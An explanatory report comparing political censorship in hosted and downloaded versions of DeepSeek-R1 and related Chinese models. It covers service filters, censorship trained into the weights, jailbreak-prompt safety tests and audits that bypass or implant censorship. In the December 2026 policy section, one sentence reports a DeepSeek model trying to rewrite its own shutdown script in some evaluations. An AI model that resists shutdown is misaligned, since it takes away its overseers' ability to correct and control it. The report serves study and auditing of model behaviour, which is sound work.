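# How censorship differs between downloaded and hosted versions of DeepSeek-R1 and other Chinese AI models

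## The two places censorship can sit, and the first tests in early 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, AI systems that write text in reply to prompts. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. A week later, Meyer (2025) reported in the Fortune article *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Meyer also reported that the app withheld answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang.

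DeepSeek offers R1 through its app, but it also published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone may download them and run R1 without contacting DeepSeek's servers. Some users soon found that the censorship was gone outside the app, while others found it intact. The difference depends partly on where the censorship sits and partly on which model each user had downloaded.

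### Ways of running an open-weight model

A developer's official service is its own app, website or API (an application programming interface, through which other software can send prompts to the model). DeepSeek offers both an official service and downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company published a policy on 3 December 2026 under which a model cleared for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for release as open weights.

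Once the weights are public, other companies can run them too. A third-party host runs the model on its own servers and sells access, so the user's questions go to that company instead of DeepSeek. Self-hosting means running the downloaded weights on hardware the user controls. Journalists usually call this running a model "locally", but some have also used the word for third-party hosts, which has caused a lot of confusion.

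Few people can self-host R1 itself, because its 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) are far too many for a laptop. DeepSeek therefore also released six distilled models, which are smaller models from other families that it trained further on text produced by R1. Four started as Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two as Llama models, from the American company Meta. The page for *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16* on Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, lists the full R1 and all six distilled models under the single name "deepseek-r1", with only a size tag to tell them apart. Someone who ran the 8-billion-parameter version and reported on "R1" was using a Llama model with extra training, whose handling of Chinese politics could owe as much to Meta as to DeepSeek.

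### Service filters and trained-in censorship

Political censorship can come from a service filter or from the model's training. A service filter is software outside the model that blocks a question or withdraws an answer. With trained-in censorship, the model itself refuses or recites the official position, even when no filter is present. Downloaded weights include the trained-in censorship but not the filter, which runs on the service operator's servers.

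Batke and Edelson describe the same division in *Service-Level Censorship*, a study of Chinese internet controls for the magazine ChinaFile. Developers can limit what a model learns or train it to give censored replies, and a separate mechanism then checks questions and answers for sensitive words during the chat. A Chinese chatbot on a server in China will therefore censor more than the same chatbot on a foreign server, where that mechanism is absent. Batke and Edelson add that some Chinese models give censored or heavily slanted answers wherever they run. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise places R1's censorship partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, Lin rejects the popular idea that it only masks a neutral model. Users who leave the app therefore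 don't get an untouched original.

Sometimes a user can tell which layer censored an answer. If the answer appears and then vanishes, a filter removed it, because downloaded weights alone include no software that could do so. A plain refusal on the official service could have come from either layer.

Chinese law gives providers reason to censor in both places. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 9 holds providers responsible as the producers of the content their services generate. Article 17 requires services able to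 sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

Article 14 comes closest to describing the two layers. A provider that discovers illegal content must act promptly, for instance by halting generation or removing the text. It must also correct the fault through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. A filter can block or remove text within seconds, but correcting the fault requires changing the model's weights.

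Companies also have practical reasons to use both keyword filters and censorship trained into the model. A company can add a phrase to a blocklist the day a scandal breaks, whereas retraining a large model is slower and more expensive. But keyword lists miss paraphrases and allusions that a trained model may recognise. Batke and Edelson note that the government does not give companies a complete list of forbidden terms, so a platform unsure what is banned may prefer to block too much. Companies liable under such unclear rules presumably consider two imperfect layers safer than one.

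However, Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, and none of the 24 articles deals with weights posted for download. A company in Finland that sells European customers access to R1 therefore has no duty under the Measures to filter anything, but the model it runs still contains any censorship DeepSeek trained into it.

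### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that a tester puts the same sensitive questions to the official service and to the bare weights. Call w the share of answers that the weights suppress on their own, and f the share of the remaining answers that the filter blocks. The service as a whole then suppresses a share h:

h = w + (1 − w)f

The filter only makes a difference to answers that the model was willing to give, which is why f multiplies (1 − w). A tester can observe h on the official service and w on the downloaded weights, and can then work out the filter's part:

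f = (h − w) / (1 − w)

Suppose the self-hosted weights suppress answers to 40 out of 100 questions (w = 0.4), and the official service suppresses 70 (h = 0.7). The filter then removes 30 of the 60 answers that the weights allowed, so f = 0.5. Subtracting w from h would give only 0.3, which understates the filter's effect.

Now suppose the tester could not run the full model and used a distilled one that suppresses only 10 of the 100. The formula then gives f = 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and the tester concludes that most of the censorship sits in the filter. The filter is the same as before, so the error comes entirely from measuring w on the wrong model.

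DeepSeek has published a comparison of this kind, but on safety rather than political censorship. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports R1's results on 1,120 safety questions with and without a filter that the company calls a "risk control system". The official service has this filter, and the paper notes that locally deployed models lack it. The questions covered discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, and the results table has no political category. R1 rejected 5.6% of the questions without the filter and 27.3% with it, so the formula gives an f of about 0.23.

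DeepSeek then added jailbreak instructions, wording designed to trick a model into answering, to questions from the same set. R1 alone now rejected 1.9%, and R1 with the filter rejected 87.3%, which puts f at about 0.87. The change in wording nearly quadrupled f, so f depends on the prompts as well as the filter, and a tester who measured w and h on different prompts would get a meaningless figure.

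The model version has to match for the same reason. *R1dacted* (2025), an audit of R1's political censorship, gave DeepSeek's earlier model V3 a set of 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. Settings matter too, because a host can place a hidden instruction, known as a system prompt, ahead of every question and choose how much randomness goes into each reply. The system prompt is part of the service, not the weights, but it can change how openly the model answers. Because replies vary from one run to the next, a single answer is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

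### The early tests

The tests of early 2025 were quick checks by journalists and bloggers. None was designed with this arithmetic in mind, but some are still informative.

In a report for Fortune, Meyer compared the official service with a distilled model. When asked in the app or on the website about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 began to type out an account of the massacre, then deleted it and suggested talking about something else. It did the same when asked about the Uyghurs. Fortune then ran the distilled 8-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. That model answered both questions and also gave information about the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, which the online R1 had not done. It refused to say whether Xi had done any bad things, but answered the same question about Donald Trump.

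This is a weak comparison of the app and the download because two things changed at once. The laptop had no service filter, but it also wasn't running R1, since the only model of that size among the six distilled ones is a Llama. The deletions are better evidence of what the filter does. The full R1 wrote about the massacre and something else removed the text, so the filter was responsible for the censorship on those questions, in that wording. The refusal about Xi came from training, because no service filter was running on the laptop. A model that will criticise Trump but not Xi more likely learned this from R1's outputs than from Meta's training.

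In Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right About Chinese AI Models*, Kevin Xu ran a broader test to check a remark by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Xi Jinping and would deny that Tiananmen happened. Xu tested a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in each of three places: Xu's own laptop, the developers' official chats, and Nebius, a third-party host with data centres in Finland and France. Xu asked each model whether any politically significant event took place in China in 1989 and whether Xi Jinping is a good president.

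| Where the model ran | DeepSeek, 1989 | DeepSeek, Xi | Qwen, 1989 | Qwen, Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's laptop (DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5) | answered | answered | answered | answered |
| Official chat | declined | declined | answered | error message |
| Nebius | refused | answered in Chinese, in the style of state media | answered | answered |

Xu concluded that censorship happens in the cloud and that the raw models are free of it. The Qwen results are broadly consistent with that conclusion, but DeepSeek's refusal on Nebius is not. Nebius is a European host with no obvious reason to install a Chinese political filter, and such a filter should have affected Qwen too. The refusal more likely came from the model's weights. The laptop copy may have answered because it was DeepSeek-V2, an older model. Xu does not give the version behind either cloud copy, but if Nebius was serving V3, the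 newest general model at the time, the results could reflect differences between model versions as well as between hosting locations. The test took less than an hour on an ageing Mac, and Xu describes it as "by no means a systematic assessment".

Two technology publications, Wired and TechCrunch, concluded instead that local copies are censored too. Munene, in *Running DeepSeek Locally Does Not Bypass Its Built-In Censorship*, a short article for Analytics Insight, reports that Wired found restrictions at both the application level and the training level. By this account, the local copy Wired tested was under instructions to avoid events such as the Cultural Revolution and to emphasize the positive side of the Chinese Communist Party. Munene attributes this to programming code that operates in every environment, which is imprecise. Downloaded weights contain no censorship program, and if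 the behaviour appears without a filter or system prompt, it comes from training. Munene doesn't name the model Wired ran or the questions it asked, so the finding is consistent with two layers of censorship but doesn't show how much each contributes.

According to Munene, TechCrunch tried DeepSeek through Groq. The model gave a detailed answer about the Kent State shootings of 1970, in which the Ohio National Guard killed four students, but replied "I cannot answer" when asked about Tiananmen Square. Both questions concern government forces firing on protesters, so a general tendency to avoid discussing violence does not explain the difference.

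Munene wrongly describes Groq's platform as locally hosted. Groq is an American company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them, which makes it a third-party host. TechCrunch's test did bypass DeepSeek's service filter, which was the important thing, but the model did not run locally. It is also uncertain which model gave the answers. Groq first announced a distilled Llama with 70 billion parameters as its DeepSeek offering, and later added a distilled Qwen with 32 billion. Neither is R1. If TechCrunch used the Llama, then a model originally developed in California had learned from R1's outputs to refuse a question about Tiananmen, while the smaller Llama on Fortune's MacBook answered one.

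### Gone or intact?

Xu's laptop test and most of the answers Fortune received suggested that DeepSeek applied the censorship on its servers and that a downloaded model escaped it, while the Wired and TechCrunch reports suggested that it was in the model. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* also cites a user of X who ran DeepSeek locally and found that it changed the subject and repeated propaganda lines. The organisation does not say which model this was. It may have been the full R1, V3 or a small distilled model, and these would not necessarily behave alike.

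Much of the dispute may therefore not have been about facts. One person reported on a Llama derivative, another on DeepSeek-V2 and a third on whatever a cloud company was serving. All of them called it DeepSeek, and each could have correctly reported what they saw. None of these accounts describes a test that gave the same prompts to the full R1 weights and to the official service, which is the comparison the formula requires.

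The tests also used very few questions. Xu asked two. Munene's account of TechCrunch's check contains two, only one of them about China, and Meyer describes five on the MacBook, one of which was about Trump. A single refusal with no filter present is enough to prove that some censorship was trained in, so the tests that found it support their conclusion better than the tests that got only answers. If the weights suppressed 40% of sensitive questions, a tester who picked two at random would still get both answered 36% of the time, and two answers out of two are statistically compatible with a suppression rate as high as about 78%.

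## The filters on DeepSeek's and other official services

One way to find out what a filter does is to compare an official service with downloaded weights. Another is to inspect the data that the service sends to the user's computer, because a service that withdraws an answer has often sent most of it already. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues used the second method on five Chinese chat websites in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at a computer security conference in February 2026. In most of the early press tests, a difference between two models could be mistaken for the effect of a filter. The second method avoids this problem because the model and the filter handle the same question in the same run.

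### How the study worked

The five services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company), Kimi (from the start-up Moonshot AI) and Alibaba's Qwen. Together with three experts on Chinese information controls, the researchers wrote 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They put each question into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, making 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they sent every query to each service five times with web search switched on, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service.

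A program opened a new chat for each query, typed the question one character at a time as a person would, and saved what appeared on the page. Meanwhile, the researchers decrypted and recorded the traffic between the browser and the server. Chat services send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it, and some pieces carry labels for the browser. In DeepSeek's traffic, for example, a normal answer ends with a label meaning "stop" and a blocked one with a label meaning "content filter". The researchers compared the traffic with the page and worked out which signals marked a block on each service.

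### Blocking at the input, search and output stages

An input block happens before the service searches the web or the model writes anything. DeepSeek and Kimi send a content-filter error instead of starting an answer. Qwen rejects the request outright, with an error code that names the input stage. Baidu-Chat and Doubao send no explicit error, so the researchers relied on indirect signs. On Doubao, they counted an input block when a pop-up suggested changing the subject and the reply contained only a fixed apology.

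If the question gets through, the service may run a web search and pass the results to the model. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after announcing its search terms but before sending any results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also sometimes sent the user's computer search results with links to pages on the forbidden topic, then stopped before starting an answer. Kimi did this most often, 121 times, or nearly a third of its blocks.

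The output filter acts after the model has started answering. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi cut the answer off with an error, and the browser replaces any displayed text with a notice. The vanishing answers that Fortune saw in January 2025 look like blocks of this kind. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the cut-off answers were on average almost as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat's server sends the whole answer, but the page then shows only a fragment of it, sometimes just a word or two.

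For example, when Qwen was asked "Who is the leader of China?", the traffic contained a complete answer that named Xi Jinping and explained that his influence comes from his position in the Communist Party. The page instead showed an error about connecting to the model, followed by a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". Someone looking only at the page could easily have concluded that Qwen's model would not name the country's leader. DeepSeek also usually blocked its answer to this question at the output stage. Kimi blocked the question itself, but only in Simplified Chinese.

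### Telling a filter from a refusal

When the model itself refuses, the traffic looks like that of any other answer. A short refusal arrives and ends normally, with no error or pop-up. Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 such refusals from DeepSeek, all with the same wording, beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". One of the questions refused was what happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, which led to a catastrophic famine. The researchers could not have identified these refusals from the page alone, because DeepSeek also displays its input blocks without any warning.

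The method could still misclassify some refusals. If a company programmed its server to send a stock refusal that looked like ordinary model output, the researchers would have attributed it to the model. But queries that were refused at least once were refused in about three out of five runs on average, which is more typical of a model's varying replies than of a fixed rule on the server.

DeepSeek's filter blocked 230 of the 1,200 attempts, over six times the number of refusals. But 87 of those blocks came before the model had begun to answer, so the traffic doesn't show what it would have written. Of the remaining 1,113 attempts, the model refused 36, so w, the share that the model suppresses on its own, is about 0.03. The filter then withdrew 143 of the other 1,077 answers, so f, the share of answers that the filter withdraws, is about 0.13.

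Both figures are rough, and w is probably too low. The input filter had already removed some of the most sensitive questions, including the Chinese-language question about Tiananmen Square. The count of refusals also leaves out answers that repeat the official line, which the researchers treated as anecdotes. When asked in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, was dismissed, Qwen replied in one of five runs that this was a normal rotation of officials. That misleading answer set off no filter signal. In the other four runs, Qwen mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

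### How often each service blocked

The table gives the number of queries that each service's filter blocked at least once in five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Stage with most blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | output |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | output |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | output |
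| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | input |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | input |

All five companies operate under the same Chinese rules, but Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao. Doubao is not necessarily the least censored of the five, because a company can also censor through training, and the table does not include refusals or slanted answers.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, along with a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but largely different ones in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but usually answered both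 in full in Chinese.

Output blocks were much less consistent. Of 349 queries whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in all five runs. (The paper's counts for each service add up to 32.) This is probably because the model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain something that triggers the filter. Answers are blocked more reliably when the question almost forces the model to write a sensitive name. For example, DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in every language.

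Because the blocking is irregular, asking a question once is an unreliable test. DeepSeek's 143 output blocks were spread across 70 queries, an average of about two in five runs per query. (The paper's text calls these input blocks, but its percentages fit only output blocks.) A tester who asked DeepSeek one of those 70 questions once would, on average, have had about a 59% chance of seeing no output block, so two journalists could ask the same question on the same day and truthfully report opposite results.

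Web search may also have made a difference. DeepSeek answered 88.3% of the time when it skipped the search, as it usually did, but only 22.4% of the time after a completed search. Foreign sources may lead the model to write things that the filter catches. The filter blocked 28 of the 33 runs in which DeepSeek's search results included Wikipedia. But Qwen blocked only about 9% of its runs with Wikipedia results, so the sources alone don't explain the blocking. DeepSeek also chooses when to search, and it may search more often for the questions that are most likely to be blocked anyway.

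In further tests on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, the researchers found the same blocking mechanisms, with equally consistent input blocks. The companies evidently applied the filters to foreign users too, although the Interim Measures do not require it.

### DeepSeek's description of its own filter

The appendix on safety tests in *DeepSeek-R1* explains how the company's "risk control system" works. After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to judge the answer against 11 written standards. V3 must write out its analysis, then list by number every standard the answer breaks. The system uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

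Most of the standards deal with matters such as hate speech, weapons, drugs, privacy and bad medical advice. The second, headed "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". For a Chinese company these presumably include the Interim Measures, though the standard names no country. The eighth forbids teaching users to get around network restrictions or reach restricted information. No standard mentions Tiananmen, Taiwan or the Communist Party, but the clause on local policies is broad enough to cover all three.

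This description fits the output blocks fairly well. The text V3 reviews changes from run to run, and V3's assessment may vary too, so irregular results are unsurprising. The description does not account for the input blocks, because V3 reviews answers and there is no answer yet at the input stage. The simplest explanation is a second list of terms that blocks a question immediately, which would also explain why those blocks never varied. A review "after each round" also doesn't explain why DeepSeek sometimes stopped an answer partway through. Either DeepSeek has described only part of its filtering, or it changed the system after the tests of March 2025.

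DeepSeek's staff created 1,120 safety questions to test the system by writing 20 in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translating them all into English. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection.

| R1's responses | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the risk control system | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| With the risk control system | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

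The filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers, but it also blocked some that GPT-4o would have rated safe. Rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe answers fell by 16.7, so safe answers fell by the other five. V3 also lost five points of safe answers when DeepSeek added the system to it. R1's rejections rose most on questions about crime, from 8.6% to 39.1%, and least on ethical questions, from 0.6% to 13.1%.

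The 28 kinds are general harms such as drug trafficking and school bullying, not Chinese politics, so the results can't be used to estimate how much political censorship the filter adds. Comparing R1's 27.3% with the 88 of 240 queries that DeepSeek's website blocked would be meaningless because the two sets of questions have almost nothing in common.

DeepSeek also advises other companies that offer R1 to install a similar system and set their own safety standards for it. Third-party hosts that follow this advice also have a service filter, though it may not target political content. Anyone testing the weights alone therefore can't assume that every host outside China is unfiltered.

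### R1 and the developer API

Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, not R1. DeepSeek describes the same risk control system for both models, so R1 probably had similar checks on the official website, but its blocking rate could be quite different. R1 writes a reasoning trace before its answer, which may give an output filter more text to check. The researchers also did not run V3 from downloaded weights, so their figures cannot show how the model would have handled the questions the input filter blocked.

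The tests covered DeepSeek's web chat but not its API, which many businesses and researchers use. DeepSeek attributes its risk control system to its "official services" without distinguishing between the two. They might differ because DeepSeek can erase an answer after displaying it on its own website but cannot retract text that the API has already delivered to a customer's program. It could still reject an API user's question or cut the answer short. Researchers who use the API as a stand-in for the app or the bare weights are therefore assuming a similarity that needs to be tested.

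### The release policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published its release policy on 3 December 2026 in a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks from AI. The company had removed the document from its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) based on copies that social media users had saved.

The policy separates what DeepSeek trains into a model from what it adds to a service. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx, lists three layers of protection: safety training in the model, guardrails around the hosted service, and measures for open-weight releases, such as licence terms and published documentation. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), in the business news outlet Yicai, DeepSeek assesses hosted and open-weight releases separately because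 the guardrails stay on its servers. For each planned open release, it therefore tests the model without them.

How strict the review is depends on how the model compares with its rivals:

- At level 1, the model falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in a given area of risk. DeepSeek may both host it and release its weights.
- At level 2, it matches or beats that model but remains behind the frontier. Releasing the weights then requires further risk analysis and the approval of DeepSeek's ethics committee.
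- At level 3, it has reached the frontier. DeepSeek will not release the weights unless its analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety.

An outside evaluation from the previous week illustrates why the company tests without guardrails. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloaded the model would get it without those guardrails.

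At level 2, DeepSeek also prioritises safeguards that still work after release, which favours training over filters. But the policy covers only cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, so it does not commit DeepSeek to measuring how much political censorship a model retains without the service filter.

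## The R1dacted audit of censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights

*R1dacted*, published in May 2025, looked for censorship in R1 itself rather than in the service that hosts it. The researchers came from two American universities and GFW Report, a group that studies China's internet filtering. They use "local censorship" to mean refusals and distortions that reflect one developer's policies and that other companies' models don't share. "Local" here doesn't refer to running a model on a local computer. "Global censorship" means refusals common to nearly all models, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb.

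### How the researchers chose their prompts

A public collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics already existed, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them too. Many asked for something harmful, so a refusal from R1 would have revealed little about Chinese politics. The researchers therefore built their own set:

1. They collected 1,965 articles from an archive of deleted Chinese web pages kept by China Digital Times, an independent media organisation. With ChatGPT's help, they drew up 96 categories of sensitive topics from this material.
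2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these topics. The researchers also searched two collections of about 85 million Reddit and Twitter posts each for clear English questions about them.
3. They discarded every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those it censored, which left 10,030.

Because of the last step, the figure of 10,030 is not a censorship rate. The paper doesn't say how many Reddit and Twitter questions R1 answered normally. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and about 1,033 of them made it into the final set (10.3% of that set), so R1 must have censored at least roughly 89% of GPT-4o's questions.

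### Empty traces and template answers

On the censored prompts, R1 replied with an empty reasoning trace. It gave a template answer in 97.3% of cases and refused in the other 2.7%.

For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that "Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". It then predicted reunification under the Communist Party and never described the movement. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". Ablove and colleagues recorded the same words from DeepSeek's website and attributed them to the model rather than the server. Their appearance in R1's output also makes that attribution more convincing.

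Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3, which gave 1,296 template answers to these prompts but only 48 refusals. The 36 refusals that Ablove and colleagues counted on the website may therefore have been a small part of V3's censorship there.

### How often R1 censors

The researchers also ran a test in which they did not select prompts based on R1's responses. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions for each of the 96 categories, and R1 received all 2,880. It censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The exceptions included the Dalai Lama, at 77%, and the Great Leap Forward, at 67%. If 67% was the lowest rate for any category, R1 censored at least 95% of the questions overall.

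This is the audit's best estimate of w, the share of answers that the weights suppress on their own. It applies only to topics on which Chinese censors had already deleted articles, so the share for all questions about China is presumably much lower. On the audited topics, a service filter could suppress at most another five answers per hundred.

GPT-4o also translated the 10,030 selected prompts into other languages. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English figure is 100% only because the researchers had removed every English prompt that R1 answered, and a second run in English might have given a lower figure. The gaps between Chinese, Korean and Farsi are more informative because none of those versions went through this selection. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training may have emphasised some languages more than others.

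The researchers saw no sign of censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate a text rather than answer a question. They tested it on the deleted articles, which GPT-4o had translated into English, and on 55 Wikipedia pages about sensitive subjects. Someone who tried out R1 by pasting in an article about Tiananmen could reasonably have concluded that the model was uncensored.

### Could a filter have caused these results?

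R1dacted attributes the censorship to R1's weights but never states, even in its appendices, where R1 ran. The researchers ran the distilled models on their own hardware and reached V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For R1, they say only that all their experiments used released open-weight models. If they rented access to R1 from a third-party host, that company could have added a filter.

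A filter is still unlikely to explain most of the results. The filters on official services replace an answer with an error or a fixed notice, whereas R1 wrote whole paragraphs that suited the topic. A keyword filter should also have reacted to the deleted articles, which R1 summarised and translated freely. The researchers got around the censorship on almost 98% of the prompts, and a filter that checked answers would probably have stopped many of those replies. A host's filter could more easily have produced the short refusals, but they make up only 2.7% of the set.

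### Related models and the conflicting user reports

The researchers gave the same 10,030 prompts to several related models.

| Model | Where it ran | Censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | not stated | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Azure | 13.4% |
| Four distilled Qwen models | researchers' own GPUs | 0.26–0.30% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion parameters | researchers' own GPUs | 0.25% |
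| Distilled Llama, 70 billion parameters | researchers' own GPUs | 0.15% |

These figures would explain many of the contradictory reports from early 2025. On these prompts, someone running the small Llama model on a laptop would almost never have seen censorship, while someone using the full R1 would have seen it constantly.

However, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found much more censorship in the distilled models. In *Steering the CensorShip*, they gave three of the distilled Qwen models 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable.

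| Distilled Qwen model | Refused | Empty trace | Empty trace, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 60% | 3.0% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 1.6% |

Nearly all the refusals followed an empty reasoning trace. Many replies that weren't refusals also followed an empty trace, and these often stayed close to the Chinese government's position. In R1dacted, the same three models had given template answers or refusals after an empty trace on fewer than 0.1% of prompts.

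*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the distilled Llama with 70 billion parameters is also more censored than Meta's original Llama. The distilled model refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and Covid-19, while the original answered on all of these topics. The distilled model must have learned these refusals when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs. So even if Groq was serving the distilled Llama, it is plausible that the DeepSeek model TechCrunch tried there refused to discuss Tiananmen.

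Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Cyberey and Evans used two public collections, and the compiler of one chose its questions partly because an earlier Qwen model refused them. Cyberey and Evans do not describe removing questions that Western models would also refuse. But R1dacted's prompts also included plain questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan, so the wording alone probably could not move the rate from under 1% to as much as 44%.

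Another possible cause is the way each program formats the prompt for the model. DeepSeek notes in its documentation for the weights that R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", and small differences in formatting can affect whether this happens. R1dacted doesn't give the exact format it used for the distilled models. If formatting is the cause, two people could run the same distilled model in different programs and see very different amounts of censorship.

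### Training a model to censor with 30 examples

R1dacted also tested how easily a model can learn this behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning. In further runs, they mixed in up to 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's censored replies, then tested each new model on 200 Taiwan questions it had not seen.

With 30 censored examples, the model censored 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). The rate was 82% with ten randomly chosen template answers and 98.5% with ten copies of one fixed refusal, each attached to a different question. Performance on other tasks changed little. With 30 censored examples instead of none, the score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, while the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 41.9% to 43.4%.

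As the researchers added more examples, the model also censored more questions on sensitive Chinese topics other than Taiwan, and it more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary biology, chemistry and physics questions.

The experiment shows that a developer could train a model to censor a topic with very little data, and that standard benchmarks might not reveal the censorship. It does not show that DeepSeek trained R1 this way. The researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate replies that R1 had already censored, so the experiment is better evidence of how censorship can be copied than of how R1 first acquired it. R1's own training also included large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of copying examples.

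It is also unclear how the result applies to DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from about 800,000 examples. The 30 censored examples were about 3% of the experiment's small training set, and the same share of DeepSeek's would be over 23,000 examples. The experiment never varied the size of the training set, so it can't show whether a few dozen censored examples would have been enough in one as large as DeepSeek's.

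### Perplexity's retrained version

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the censorship and released the result as R1-1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity then collected 40,000 prompts on these topics and trained R1 on factual answers that included reasoning. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages, in which human annotators and AI models judged whether the answers were evasive.

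R1dacted tested R1-1776 independently through Perplexity's API. On the 10,030 prompts, it gave no template answers and no refusals.

The researchers also compared the accuracy of R1-1776's answers with those the original R1 gave once its censorship was bypassed. They sampled 600 prompts and had two OpenAI models judge which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Retraining may have made R1 less accurate on these subjects, but the test measured only which answer the judges preferred, not how many errors either contained. No human checked the answers against a reference.

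Retraining may not have erased the censorship completely. Rager and colleagues tested R1-1776-70B, a smaller model that Perplexity had based on the distilled Llama. At 16-bit precision, it refused none of the politically sensitive topics they compared. After quantization, which compressed it to 8 bits per parameter to save memory, it refused ten groups of them. Its reply about Tiananmen again had an empty trace and the familiar refusal. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the compressed version, and the problem lasted until a fix in early April 2025. People who run models at home often use compressed weights, so a test of the full-precision model may not predict what they will see.

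### When the trace and the answer disagree

An empty trace does not always mean censorship. In a balanced sample of 300 replies from the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama, Rager and colleagues found an empty trace in 96% of refusals, but only 60% of the replies with an empty trace were refusals. If half of the sample were refusals, about 96 of the 150 other replies also had empty traces. Some were short answers to harmless questions, while others were longer replies that repeated official Chinese positions.

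Rager and colleagues then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three, including one about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning made the model more likely to start its answer with "Sorry", but rarely caused a refusal by itself.

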